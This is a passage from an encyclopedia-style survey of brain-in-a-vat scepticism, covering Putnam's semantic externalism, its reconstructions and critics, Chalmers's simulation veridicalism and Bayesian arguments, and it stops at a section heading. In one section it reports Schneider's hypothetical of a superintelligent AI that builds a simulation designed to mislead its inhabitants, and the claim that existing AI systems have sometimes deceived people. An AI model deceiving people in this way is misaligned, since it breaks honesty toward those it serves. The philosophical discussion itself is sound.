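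In the same chapter, Putnam considers a machine with no sense organs or limbs that converses so well by typed messages that people cannot tell it from a person. It can chat about apples but would not recognise one. Putnam held that its words do not refer to anything, just as the ant's line does not depict Churchill. He thought it made no difference that its programmers had seen apples, since the machine would keep talking in the same way if all the apples vanished. Language models have revived the question, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use externalism to argue for the opposite answer. Even if a model takes in only text, that text has a history that leads back to things in the world, which may be enough for reference. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains that people who never met Shakespeare can refer to him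 because they belong to a community whose use of his name is causally related to him in the right way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that, according to Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, anyone who borrows a word's reference must intend to use the word as others do. Putnam set a similar condition, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), and philosophers disagree about whether language models can meet it.

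Putnam's BIVs have no such history. Everyone they learned words from was also in a vat, and none of them has ever seen or touched a tree, or heard about one from somebody who had.

### What a BIV means by "vat"

A BIV cannot literally speak, but it can seem to itself to say "I am a brain in a vat." Putnam suggests that its word "vat" might refer to a vat "in the image", meaning the vat-like experiences that the computer gives it, to the electrical impulses that cause those experiences, or to the features of the computer program that are responsible for the impulses. Anthony Brueckner, in an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers the third, because a program feature that recurs whenever the BIV has experiences of a tree plays the role for its word "tree" that trees play for ours. On such readings, many of a BIV's beliefs may be true.

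A BIV's sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false on all three readings. If the words refer to images, the sentence means that the BIV is having experiences of being a brain in a vat, which is false because the computer gives it experiences of having a body. If they refer to program features, the sentence means that the BIV is one program feature located inside another, but the BIV is a brain, not a program feature. The same reasoning applies to impulses. And if a BIV's words refer to nothing, the sentence expresses no claim, so it isn't true either.

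Putnam concluded from this that "we are brains in a vat" is necessarily false, and he seems to have thought his argument was complete. But as Michael McKinsey explains in the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam has so far shown only that a BIV speaks truly when it says "I am not a brain in a vat." It can say this truly while being a brain in a vat because its sentence does not mean what ours means. Imagine a man born in a prison whose inmates call the exercise yard "outside". Standing in the yard, he can truly say "I am outside" while he is still in prison.

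Putnam therefore needs a way to infer a fact about the speaker from the truth of a sentence. Much of the later literature is about whether he can do so without assuming that he is not a BIV.

### Removing the quotation marks

Brueckner offered one of the first reconstructions in 1986. It considers both possibilities in turn:

1. Either I am a BIV and speak vat-English, or I am not a BIV and speak English.
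2. If I am a BIV, my sentence "I am a BIV" is true only if I am a program feature of a certain kind.
3. If I am a BIV, I am not a program feature, so my sentence is false.
4. If I am not a BIV and speak English, my sentence is true only if I am a BIV, so again it is false.
5. So my sentence "I am a BIV" is false.

The conclusion is still about a sentence. To reach one about the speaker, Brueckner considered adding a principle of *disquotation*: my sentence "I am not a BIV" is true if and only if I am not a BIV. The principle seems trivial, and speakers of either English or vat-English can utter it truly, but Brueckner objected that they say different things by it. In vat-English it yields only the conclusion that I am not a certain kind of program feature, which does not show that I am not a BIV. In English it yields the right conclusion, but to know that I am using it in English I would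 already have to know that I am not a BIV, so the argument begs the question.

Wright's 1992 reconstruction also uses disquotation, but doesn't require specifying what a BIV's words refer to. Wright calls the language of BIVs, if they have one, BIVese.

1. My language disquotes.
2. In BIVese, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in vats.
3. In my language, "brain in a vat" is a meaningful expression.
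4. So in my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats.
5. So my language is not BIVese.
6. If I am a BIV, my language, if I have one, is BIVese.
7. So I am not a BIV.

Wright thinks Brueckner asks too much of someone who disquotes. You can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. In the same way, Wright argues, you can know that "snow" in your language refers to snow even if externalism means you lack some further knowledge of what kind of stuff snow is. By 1992 Brueckner too seemed to accept disquotation, reasoning that it is part of understanding one's own language, whichever language that is.

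The argument works only in the first person. Suppose we replace "I" and "my" with Wright's name, and suppose he is a brain in a vat. His language disquotes, and "brain in a vat" means something in it, but we cannot infer that the phrase means the same in his language as in ours. Wright denies that this is a flaw in the original argument, because anyone who runs it for himself must run it in his own language. But nobody can use the argument to find out whether someone else is in a vat.

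Bob Hale objected to the second premise in 2000, and McKinsey considers the objection powerful. Anyone can accept the first and third premises, even a BIV. But BIVese disquotes too, so someone speaking BIVese would say something false by uttering the second premise. The premise is therefore true only if the speaker is using another language and so is not a BIV. Hale concluded that Putnam assumes what he is trying to prove.

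This seems too quick. The premises of a valid argument can't all be true if its conclusion is false, so of course a BIV could not truly assert all of Wright's. The argument begs the question only if you need a reason to believe that you are not a BIV *before* you can have a reason to believe the premises. Your reason for the second premise seems to come from thinking about ants and Twin Earth, which doesn't assume anything about where your brain is. It is harder to say whether, once you accept that premise, you can still take it for granted that your own phrase "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats.

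Thorpe and Wright think that, up to a point, you can assume you have the concepts you seem to have. They say that a proof should be able to move someone who begins with an open mind about its conclusion. The sceptic who tells you about vats is not suggesting that you cannot think at all, so you can keep the assumption until she gives you a specific reason to doubt it. On the charge of begging the question, they return the Scottish verdict "Charge Not Proven". They stop short of "Not Guilty" because their defence relies on what this sceptic has left unchallenged and gives no evidence that you have the concepts. An unchallenged assumption may be perfectly reasonable, but it does not certify what people derive from it.

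### Could a BIV run the same argument?

A BIV could go through Wright's argument word for word and accept its conclusion. Perhaps you are that BIV and have proved only that you are not a program feature. Brueckner came to think this worry was unfounded. If the argument is sound, it proves what it appears to prove, even if someone on Alpha Centauri uses the same sentences to prove that muons move rapidly. Thorpe and Wright add that a BIV cannot even have the worry. It would have to compare the thought that it is not a BIV with the thought it has actually proved, and it cannot think the first, so anyone who can make the comparison is not a BIV.

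Wright uses another case to show that a semantic argument can be sound and still give no comfort. Suppose a distant planet, Twin Earth, is an exact duplicate of Earth, down to the chemistry of its water, and you are afraid that someone will move you there without your noticing. After ten years there, your word "Edinburgh" would come to refer to Twin Earth's Edinburgh. You can then make an argument just like Wright's. In the language of people who have spent ten years on Twin Earth, "Edinburgh" does not refer to Edinburgh, but in your language it does, so you have not spent the last ten years there. You also know that you will be able to run this argument soundly at any time in the future, so it seems you can be sure that nobody will ever move you.

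Something has clearly gone wrong. If someone did move you, your phrase "Twin Earth" would eventually refer to the planet you had left, since that would be the twin of the one you were on. You would then be proving that you had not spent the last ten years on Earth, which would be true. The argument is sound before and after the change in reference, but it proves different things, and you cannot tell when its meaning has changed. Wright thinks that Putnam's scenario avoids this difficulty because a lifelong BIV is never moved, so it never had an earlier language in which it could have expressed the fear properly.

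### Trees and water

In 2003 Brueckner considered a simpler argument, which mentions trees and does without any account of what a BIV's words refer to:

1. If I am a BIV, my word "tree" does not refer to trees.
2. My word "tree" refers to trees.
3. So I am not a BIV.

The second premise seems to require that trees exist, which nobody who takes the vat scenario seriously can assume. So Brueckner weakened it to "If my word 'tree' refers, then it refers to trees" and adjusted the first premise to match. He thought he could know the weaker premise just by understanding his own language.

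McKinsey doubts that adding "if" helps. On a widely held view, the function of a word like "tree" is to pick out a natural kind. If there were no such kind, the word would contribute nothing to any sentence containing it, and the weakened premise would express nothing true or false. He also thinks that Hale's objection applies to the first premise. In *Brains in Vats and Semantic Externalism*, Rinner argues that neither this argument nor Brueckner's earlier one shows that the vat hypothesis is inconsistent with externalism, though he does not claim to show that the two are consistent.

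Brueckner also considered the objection that trees might turn out to be program features, just as Putnam had argued elsewhere that, for all we can know by reflection, cats might turn out to be robots. A BIV's word "tree" would then refer to trees. Brueckner replied that this objection would undermine the sceptic's own argument. If trees are program features, you could be a BIV and still have trees around you, so the sceptic can no longer use the vat to cast doubt on your belief that there are trees around you.

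Ted Warfield dispensed with talk of words altogether in 1998:

1. I think that water is wet.
2. A brain in a vat could not think this if its world were otherwise empty.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat.

An "otherwise empty" world contains only the brain and whatever sustains it. Warfield held that he could know both premises without using his senses, the first by introspection and the second from thought experiments like Twin Earth.

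McKinsey objects that this would let us know too much. Suppose a man called Garrison thinks that Donald is clueless. On a common externalist view, nobody could have that thought unless Donald existed. If Garrison could know by introspection alone that he has it, he could deduce that Donald exists without investigating the world. But surely nobody can discover another person's existence by introspection and deduction. McKinsey concludes that externalism about thoughts is incompatible with unrestricted introspective access to them. Anyone who keeps externalism, he says, should accept that introspection reveals only the part of a thought that doesn't depend on the outside world. Warfield needs externalism for his second premise, so on McKinsey's view he could not know the first by introspection alone.

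An externalist can answer one version of this complaint, which is that if outside causes fix what you are thinking, you could easily be wrong about what you are thinking. Wright replies that the same causes also fix the content of your belief about your thought. If "water" in your thought refers to XYZ, then "water" in your report of that thought also refers to XYZ, so the report matches the thought. But this doesn't explain how you could know by introspection that there is water, or that you are not in a vat.

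Thorpe and Wright illustrate the difficulty with an example. A zoologist with malaria is canoeing up a river in the Amazon basin when she sees a huge jaguar on a sandbank and thinks, "That cat really is a magnificent specimen." Then she wonders whether she is feverish and seeing things. She remembers a theory that a thought about "that cat" requires a real cat for it to be about. She reasons that she is having such a thought, so there is a cat, so she isn't hallucinating. This is obviously no way to check, because once she doubts whether the cat is there, she can't assume that she is having a genuine thought about it. The illusion of having one would feel the same to her.

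Thorpe and Wright think that whether Warfield is in a better position than the zoologist depends on what a BIV can think. If a BIV's words refer to program features, then the vat scenario casts doubt on *which* thoughts you have but not on whether you have any, and they think you may keep trusting your grasp of your own concepts. If a BIV can't have contentful thoughts at all, Putnam's argument is no better than the zoologist's. They point out that Putnam said very little about what it takes for a causal connection to produce reference, and that later work has added little.

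### A concept that the sceptic cannot withhold

McKinsey thinks that none of these arguments shows, without begging the question, that an arbitrary person is not a BIV. He has a more modest proposal, which uses the sceptic's own words against her. Her closure argument opens with the claim that you know that if you have a body, you are not a BIV. From there he reasons:

1. You know that if you have a body, you are not a BIV.
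2. So you have the concept of a BIV.
3. No BIV has the concept of a BIV.
4. So you are not a BIV.

He says that once you have worked this out, you know that you are not a BIV, so the sceptic's ignorance premise is false. You don't beg the question by relying on the first line, because you are only taking it from the sceptic.

The last step is less secure than it looks, because you can know a conclusion by deducing it only if you know the premises. If you have only assumed the sceptic's first line for the sake of argument, you have shown that you are not a BIV *if* that line is true, but not that you *know* you are not one. However, a sceptic who wants to persuade you can hardly make this objection, because her argument will persuade you only if you can recognise that its first line is true. Nor can she reply that you might not understand the word "BIV", since her argument would then give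 you nothing to worry about. The proposal seems to work against her, provided that the causal constraint is correct. It also seems to work against a sceptic who uses this scenario in the underdetermination argument, since she too has to suppose that you understand both hypotheses.

But you can win the exchange without having a reason to believe that you are outside a vat. In Thorpe and Wright's example, a sceptic suggests that nobody in your community has ever come across any water, and that all your experiences of it have been hallucinations. You can answer her in the same way, by saying that if you understand what she means by "water", somebody must have come across some, and if you don't, she has told you nothing. This reply is as effective as McKinsey's, yet few philosophers would accept it as a way of finding out, from an armchair, that there is water.

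### Scenarios that leave the sceptic's words alone

Putnam's argument does not apply to a person whose brain was put in a vat last night, because she learned the words "brain" and "vat" in the usual way and their reference has not had time to change. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Brueckner called this limitation hard to dispute. She would still be right about much of the world outside her vat, but in a version Wright describes, a demon did nothing until yesterday, then destroyed the material world and began to supply your experiences. Nearly everything you believe about the current state of the material world would then be false, even though all your words would still mean what they always did.

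Thorpe (2018), in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, argues that Putnam's argument is useful against scepticism even though the sceptic can change the example, which led many philosophers to infer the opposite. If your brain was put in a vat a year ago, most of what you believe about the time before that could still be true. You believe, for example, that nobody then was close to being able to keep a brain in a vat and that nobody had a motive to do it to you. The sceptic's closure argument doesn't undermine these beliefs, so you can use them to reject her scenario. She might move the operation further back so that you can't rely on them. But Thorpe thinks that if she moved it back far enough, you would have entered the vat before you could acquire the concept of a brain, and Putnam's argument would apply again.

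She could also reverse the story, so that you were in a vat for most of your life and acquired a body a year ago. That calls your older beliefs into question but not the recent ones, and nothing you have seen this year suggests that anyone has ever had the technology to keep a brain in a vat. If she combines the two stories, so that you went straight from one vat into another, you never had time to learn what a brain is, and Putnam's argument applies again.

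Thorpe's reply is good against the sceptic he has in mind, who lets your beliefs stand until she has given you a reason to doubt them. A sceptic who demanded a defence of all your beliefs at once would not let you use what you believed last year to argue that you are not in a vat now. Thorpe and Wright later described a scenario that is harder to dismiss. You grew up normally and went into the vat a few years ago, recently enough for your words to keep their meaning. Since then the computer has given you all your beliefs about what technology can do, either by programming them directly or by faking the experience of learning them. Thorpe and Wright leave it to their readers to decide whether this succeeds. It seems to give the sceptic what she needs, because you cannot appeal to a belief about technology if the computer might have put it there. But the computer has to interfere with more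 than your present senses, so the scenario is closer to global corruption than an ordinary vat is.

A sceptic might instead leave out the vat and say only that your experiences fit your beliefs but your beliefs about the world are all false. You could probably understand this even if it were true, since you would still have experiences and beliefs. But Thorpe and Wright think this is a much weaker challenge. They compare it to a murder inquiry in which all the evidence points to Jon. If a junior officer says only that perhaps Jon didn't do it, the detective has no reason to reconsider. But if the officer points out that Jon has an identical twin with access to the knife and a motive to frame him, the detective has another explanation of the evidence and should keep the inquiry open.

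Descartes's deceiver is a less clear case. His victim has no brain, so an argument about the words "brain" and "vat" does not cover its situation. The victim would still have a mind, experiences and beliefs, so it might be able to describe much of what was happening to it, which would weaken a reply like McKinsey's. But Wright shows that Putnam's argument can be adapted to any hypothesis that would change the reference of even one of your words. If a demon caused all your experiences of trees, your word "tree" would presumably refer to something in the demon, and you could argue from there as Brueckner does. If the demon acted on whim, with no stable pattern behind the experiences, your words would have nothing to refer to. Brueckner suggests that this hypothesis undermines itself, since if it were true you would not be thinking about any sceptical argument. That may be right, but on Thorpe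 and Wright's account, this is the case in which the reply becomes as weak as the feverish zoologist's.

### A predicament that we could not describe

Putnam's main aim was to refute *metaphysical realism*, rather than to defeat the sceptic. Metaphysical realism is the view that the world is so independent of our thinking that even an ideal theory, one that fitted all possible evidence and could not be improved by our own standards, might be false. Putnam treated the vat as a model of that possibility, and hoped to rule out the possibility by ruling out the vat.

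Wright accepts the argument about vats but doesn't think it can be extended to rule out every predicament of this kind. Putnam's brains in vats cannot form the concepts they would need to describe the most basic facts about their world. We can see this because we have those concepts. There might likewise be basic facts about our own world that we lack the concepts to describe. Putnam's method disproves any particular story of this kind that we can understand, but if we were in such a situation, we could not understand the true story. So the most we can conclude is that if we are in a predicament like theirs, we cannot say what it is.

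Putnam replied in 1994 that even the general worry relies on notions such as cause, space and fundamental law, which creatures in such a predicament would not have. Thorpe and Wright think the worry can be stated with fewer notions, as the claim that there are states of affairs that we cannot represent in thought and that would matter enormously to us if we could know of them. They also point out that the realist's claim is about what is possible, and that Putnam's argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that we *are* not brains in vats, not that we could not have been.

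It is debatable how much of this should trouble anyone who wants Putnam to answer the sceptic. Thorpe and Wright describe the predicament as ignorance rather than error, and it gives no reason to think any ordinary belief is false. A brain in a vat might be right about nearly everything it can think about and still have no idea what sort of world it lives in.

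## If we were in such a scenario, would our beliefs be false?

On Putnam's account of reference, a lifelong brain in a vat might be right about most of its surroundings, since its word "tree" could refer to something in the computer. Some philosophers use this possibility to answer scepticism. They hold that if we were in a scenario that threatens every belief about the external world at once, most of our beliefs about that world would still be true. David Chalmers calls this view *veridicalism* in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018).

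A veridicalist can accept the ignorance premise, that you do not know that you are not a BIV, but she rejects the first line of the closure argument, which says that if you have a body, you are not a BIV. If a BIV has a body made of bits, you can know that you have a body without knowing whether you are a BIV. The sceptic may object that she defined a BIV as a brain with no body. Chalmers therefore describes the scenario neutrally, as one in which a brain takes its inputs from a computer, and leaves open what else is true. If the sceptic adds that the brain has no body, she still has to show that the familiar story about vats and computers would make this true.

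### Flowers made of paper, and of nothing

The American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma defended a view of this kind in *Descartes' Evil Genius* (1949), with two stories about a man called Tom. In the first, the evil genius turns everything into paper, including the flowers. Tom soon finds out, because paper flowers do not feel or smell like flowers. In the second, the genius destroys everything but gives Tom exactly the experiences he would have had anyway, so Tom notices nothing. The genius wants his achievement recognised, so he whispers "Flowers?" until Tom grows suspicious, and then tells him that the flowers are an illusion. When Tom cannot see what he means, the genius puts the flowers in front of a mirror and explains that the reflection is a thin illusion and the flowers are a thick one.

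Bouwsma argues that people call something an illusion when more looking, touching or smelling could expose it. The genius can detect his own trick only through a sense that humans lack. He perceives no flowers through that sense, but Tom never meant anything by "flower" that depended on it, so nobody has deceived him.

Chalmers likes the conclusion but not the argument, because we can make sense of an illusion that nobody could discover. For example, a forged painting is still a forgery even if a fire has destroyed every record that could expose it.

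Another argument for the same conclusion relies on causes. Donald Davidson held that the simplest beliefs are about whatever causes them. Richard Rorty concluded that when a brain in a vat seems to say that it is eating tofu, it means something like "I am hooked up to a certain sector of the hard drive", which is true. Chalmers objects that a cause is not enough for reference, since chemists' talk of "phlogiston" had causes too and referred to nothing. He also objects that some words, such as "three", "see" and "philosopher", do not seem to change their reference with the speaker's surroundings. So if a BIV thinks that it is talking to three philosophers, finding something in the computer for "philosopher" to refer to cannot make the thought true.

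### The vat as a creation story

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, starts from claims about the world instead of a theory of reference. The title alludes to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and connect their brains to a simulated city. He considers three hypotheses:

1. Physical processes consist of computations at a deeper level.
2. Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
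3. Your mind lies outside physical space and time, and exchanges inputs and outputs with the things in it.

Chalmers considers three hypotheses, none of which gives you a reason to stop believing in tables. The first is that particles consist of bits, in which case tables still exist and still consist of particles. The second is that beings outside physical space and time created the physical world, and many religious people already believe this. The third is that your mind is outside physical space but interacts with things in it, and Descartes believed something like this. Now suppose that all three are true, and that the creators designed the computations as a simulation of a world. Your mind then gets its inputs from a designed simulation, and always has, which is what the hypothesis of a lifelong simulation says. Chalmers argues that the simulation hypothesis also implies the combined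 hypothesis. If he is right, and if your belief in tables is true under the combined hypothesis, it is also true under the simulation hypothesis.

People resist the step from a simulation back to physical processes. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, they reason, so a simulated table shouldn't be a table either. Chalmers argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics, with an element that tracks each particle, could turn out to be what physics consists of. If scientists found such a computation beneath the atoms, they would still believe in atoms after learning what ran it, or that someone had intended it as a simulation. Chalmers doesn't claim that all simulations are real, because the computation must also cause our experiences in the right way, which a simulation with nobody connected to it does not do.

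One objection is that the brain thinks it is walking in the sun when it is in a dark room. Chalmers replies that the brain is in a dark room, but the person may not be. If Descartes was right that minds have no place in space, an angel inspecting your mind would find no sunlight falling on it, but the angel would be wrong to conclude that you were not outdoors.

### What plays the role of mass

The 2018 paper adds a theory of why this should be so. *Structuralism*, in the sense Chalmers needs, says that physical words pick things out by the role they play. Mass, for example, is whatever property makes things hard to accelerate, makes them subject to gravity and normally causes experiences of heaviness. The philosopher Frank Ramsey provided a way of writing this down. Take a theory that mentions mass, T(mass), and put a variable in place of the word:

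∃φ T(φ)

This says that some property does everything the theory says mass does, without saying what that property is like in itself. Everyday claims allow the same treatment. "There is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me" becomes

∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3)

where R₁ and R₂ describe the roles of mass and distance. If the descriptions used only logic and mathematics, any world with the right number of objects would satisfy them, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in the 1920s. Chalmers therefore lets them mention causes, laws and experiences as well. His argument then runs:

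1. Every physical claim is equivalent to a structural claim.
2. If the structural claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.
3. So if a physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.

He restricts this to positive claims, because a simulation also contains extra things, such as the computer.

To support the second premise, he points out that a complete simulation has a data structure for every physical object and a stored value for every physical property. When one physical event causes another, one change in the computer causes another, and some of these changes cause the brain's experiences. So something in the computer plays the role of the table in front of you, and by the first premise it is a table, though a digital one.

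Simulated mass would still be a little odd, because it would not be fundamental, its laws would hold only as long as the simulators let them, and each cause would produce its effect through a processor. Chalmers replies that we could discover similar things about an ordinary world, for instance that a god sustains every law of nature, and that we would not then conclude that nothing has mass.

Chalmers agrees that a perfect simulation of the Empire State Building on somebody's computer does not weigh 331 million kilograms. On his view, "mass" refers to the property that plays the mass role *for us*. If we live outside any simulation, that property is not computational, so the building in the computer lacks it. If we have always lived in a simulation, the property is computational, and the building in Manhattan has it. So an onlooker who says "the brain in the vat has no hands" and the brain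 that says "I have hands" can both be right, because they use "hands" for different things.

The first premise is more contentious than the second, and space is the hardest case for it. We seem to know what it is for something to be square or three metres away, and this seems to be more than knowing that some property plays a certain role. If our beliefs about space depend on that extra knowledge, they are false in a vat, where no object is in the place it seems to be. Chalmers grants that experience may present space in this way. But physics gives us little reason to think the world contains space of that kind. In relativity, lengths depend on the frame of reference, and some theories derive space from something that is not spatial. People can accept all this and still believe that someone is six feet tall, so the belief apparently never required space of that kind.

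This is a good reply, though it depends on how broad the concept of space is. The concept survived relativity, but a pattern of voltages, or of thoughts in a demon's mind, is much further from what anyone had in mind. Jonathan Vogel has also argued that the simulated counterparts of spatial relations differ from real ones in structure.

### Which scenarios the argument covers

The argument works best for a simulation that has lasted all your life and copies a whole world. In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers holds that we cannot know that we are not in a simulation, but that if we are in one, the objects around us are real.

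Other scenarios make more beliefs false. Chalmers agrees that someone who entered a vat last night is wrong about where she is, because her idea of the world still refers to the one outside. He also agrees that people in a recently created world are wrong about much of the past. If the simulators copied only California, you are wrong about Nevada, and if they copied only large objects, you are wrong about electrons. Chalmers thinks the predicament in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose home town is a set full of actors, is worse than the one in *The Matrix*, because Truman is wrong about so much beyond his immediate surroundings.

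Whether Descartes's demon would make your beliefs false depends on how he produces your experiences. If he decides what to show you by keeping a complete model of a world in his head, then on this view he has made a world out of his thoughts, and that world contains tables. For nearly all your beliefs about the external world to be false, your experiences would have to arise by chance, with nothing behind their regularity. Chalmers concedes that those beliefs would be false in this case, but thinks we can reject it because it explains nothing.

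The sceptic's scenario needs a cause that would produce the same evidence we have. If Chalmers is right, a cause orderly enough to do that has enough structure to make many of our beliefs true. If the sceptic leaves out the cause, she can say only that we might be wrong, without explaining how.

Our evidence might come from a cause with much less structure than a world. Eric Schwitzgebel suggests a simulation of one city, with false news from everywhere else and false memories for anyone who seems to have travelled. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that such a simulation is hard to keep small. If you live in a simulated New York and remember a long video call with a friend in California, something had to produce your friend's half of the conversation, and you would have noticed if it were a crude model. The same applies to everyone else New Yorkers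 have dealt with, so the simulators soon need billions of people. They could avoid this by tampering directly with people's memories and reasoning, which Chalmers treats as a separate and particularly difficult problem. He does not claim to have ruled out small simulations, and allows at least a 10% chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one.

Structuralism may also fail to protect our beliefs about other people, since a simulation might reproduce their behaviour without their experiences. Helton (2023) argues that structuralism does not secure knowledge of other minds, even when combined with functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind is having states with the right causal roles. Chalmers doubts that anything could behave so convincingly without being conscious, and says that if it could, this would threaten our beliefs about minds more than our beliefs about physical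 things. That may be so, but to most parents, being wrong about whether their children feel anything would matter more than being wrong about physical objects.

### A real world built to mislead

Susan Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), accepts that a simulated world would be real but argues that it could still deceive its inhabitants. She imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI who makes a simulation as unlike her own world as possible. Pandora gives it invented laws of nature, a fake history and a made-up religion, and fills it with AIs that spread disinformation. The things in this world exist, but Schneider calls the world illusory in another sense, because Pandora designed it to mislead people about it. Scientists who simulate the climate also simplify, but they aim for accuracy.

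She argues only that if we are probably in a simulation, its maker is likely to be an advanced AI, and that we cannot dismiss the possibility that this AI would deceive us, since existing AI systems have sometimes deceived people. She thinks the chance may be below ten per cent.

Chalmers replies that someone who intends to deceive may not succeed. If the machines in *The Matrix* think they have tricked people into believing in tables, they have made a philosophical mistake. Invented laws don't have to mislead anyone either. They are the laws of the world that Pandora's people live in, and a physicist there who discovers them has learned something true. She is wrong only if she thinks they are also the laws of Pandora's world. Chalmers accepts that a simulation could be full of misinformation about particular matters, as ordinary life is, but he doesn't clearly see how a simulator could deceive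 people about everything.

The reply works better for beliefs about laws than for beliefs about history. Suppose Pandora started her simulation a century ago and planted ruins and chronicles of an ancient empire. No such empire ever existed in the world her people live in, so their beliefs about it are false even if their words refer to that world. Chalmers has suggested that if simulators use a detailed model of the past to create someone's memories, the model may make many of those memories true. But Pandora doesn't need a model of an empire to create a few ruins and chronicles, any more than a novelist needs one to write historical fiction. She can therefore make most of her people's beliefs about the distant past false while their beliefs about the tables in front of them remain true.

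### Would true beliefs be enough?

Yuval Avnur (2023), in *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, grants that people in vats have true beliefs about tables but argues that the sceptical problem remains. The sceptic says you do not know whether there is a table here, because you might be a brain in a vat. The veridicalist says you know there is a table, but not whether it is a simulated table or a demon's idea. Both agree that you do not know what is causing your experience of a table, and Avnur thinks this was the real worry.

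He supports this with an invented word. Suppose the sceptic uses "tabby" for whatever causes her table experiences, as long as it has roughly the causal role of a table. She can then say that she knows there are tabbies. She has learned nothing about the world by coining a word, yet she can rule out exactly the same possibilities as a veridicalist who says that there are tables, and the two disagree only about whether tabbies should be called "tables".

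In correspondence that Avnur reports, Chalmers objected that veridicalism at least saves our ordinary beliefs. Avnur answers that losing those beliefs was alarming only because it meant we knew very little about the world, and that we still know very little if we cannot say what lies behind our experiences. He adds that Hume and Berkeley described the problem this way, and that the concern with everyday beliefs came later.

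A veridicalist can say that we have always lived with this sort of ignorance. Nobody knows what, if anything, lies beneath the particles of current physics, and few people worry about it. Avnur points out that physicists may yet find out, whereas someone who cannot tell whether a machine is producing all her evidence can never find out what tables ultimately are, since the machine could supply the result of any experiment. This seems right, and it makes the comparison with unfinished science less reassuring than Chalmers suggests. But the veridicalist may still have achieved something. The sceptic's conclusion seemed to be that there might be no tables, which is different from not knowing what tables are made of, even if both leave us equally unable to say what is out there.

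A lifelong vat would make all our ordinary beliefs false only on certain assumptions about what those beliefs are about. If believing that there is a table in front of you includes believing that it is not digital, or that it occupies space in a way no computer could reproduce, your belief is false in a vat. If the belief requires only something that plays the role of a table, it is true. Chalmers takes the second view, and remarks that "it is because we demand so little that we know so much." But people are also inclined to believe, once the question comes up, that no machine is producing the table, and that belief would be false in a vat whatever "table" means. A sceptic can apply the underdetermination argument to that belief instead, by asking whether your evidence favours a world without the machine over a world with it. Saying that both worlds contain tables does not answer her question.

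## Can experience make it less probable that we are deceived?

According to the parity premise, your evidence gives you no better reason to believe that you live in an ordinary world than that you are in a vat. We can check this premise using Bayes' rule, a rule of probability theory that specifies exactly how evidence should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis.

### How evidence changes a probability

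Before learning some evidence E, a person gives a hypothesis H a certain probability, P(H), called its *prior*. Afterwards she gives it a new probability, P(H | E), called its *posterior* and read as "the probability of H given E". Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

She multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, which is how probable E would be if H were true, and divides by how probable E was overall. To compare two hypotheses, she multiplies the ratio of their priors by the ratio of their likelihoods. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio is one and their relative odds stay the same.

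Now let D be the hypothesis that a deceiver is showing you exactly the experiences you have, E. If D is true, you are certain to have E, so P(E | D) = 1 and the rule becomes:

P(D | E) = P(D) / P(E)

If a hypothesis entails some evidence, learning that evidence cannot lower the hypothesis's probability. The new probability is the old one divided by the probability of the evidence, which is never greater than one. The hypothesis therefore becomes more probable unless the evidence was already certain or the hypothesis already had a probability of zero.

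For example, suppose D has a prior of 0.01 and the ordinary world has a prior of 0.99, and that E has a probability of 1 under D and 0.8 in the ordinary world. Then P(E) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.802, and the posterior of D is 0.01 / 0.802, or about 0.0125, so observing E has made deception slightly more probable. The philosopher Roger White has used this result to argue against trusting the senses by default.

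You would still be confident that the world is ordinary, at odds of about 79 to 1, but only because you started at 99 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would end up with a probability of about 0.56 that there is a deceiver.

### A vat that could show you anything

The result applies only to a hypothesis that entails the evidence. The bare statement "I am a brain in a vat" does not entail that you will see a kitchen when you walk into one. In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) argues that this hypothesis predicts almost nothing, so ordinary experience counts heavily against it.

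He illustrates the point with a computer program that gives each of a million pixels a random colour. He made 200 such images, and they all looked like static. He also saw no pattern when he played them as a slide show at ten a second. Nearly all the sequences of experiences that a computer could feed a brain would be just as meaningless. If each sequence is equally probable, a brain in a vat has almost no chance of seeming to live among tables and trees.

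A sceptic can object that scientists would choose what to show the brain. Huemer agrees that this is the better way to think about it, but says that very few possible scientists would choose a life like yours. Others might prefer to give the brain constant pleasure, a funny story, or the sensation of purple. Even scientists who wanted to give it a dull life in the early twenty-first century would need equipment that ran without noticeable delays and an enormous program that showed no bugs.

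Suppose the vat hypothesis gives your experience a likelihood of 0.0001 instead of 1. With the same priors, its posterior falls from 0.01 to about 0.0000013. If you had started at even odds, it would still fall to about 0.0001.

But the ordinary hypothesis, that we perceive a real physical world, doesn't predict your exact experiences either, since you might have been an octopus or been born in the twenty-sixth century. Huemer therefore compares how well the hypotheses predict broad features of experience, such as things seeming to last and behave regularly. He admits that a physical world could have been chaotic, so the ordinary hypothesis has to include lasting objects that obey laws. The vat hypothesis has to include them too, since a brain, a tank and a computer are lasting objects, but it still leaves open what the brain will experience.

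All of this relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. A well-known difficulty is that the rule can give different answers depending on which possibilities you treat as equally probable. Suppose someone drove 100 miles in between one and two hours. If every duration is equally probable, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But if every speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally probable, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer, because the speed explains the duration. He admits he has no complete rule for choosing between such answers, but he thinks the vat hypothesis does badly whether one counts possible experiences or possible scientists. A sceptic who disagrees needs to offer a way of counting on which it does well.

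### The deceiver who wanted exactly this

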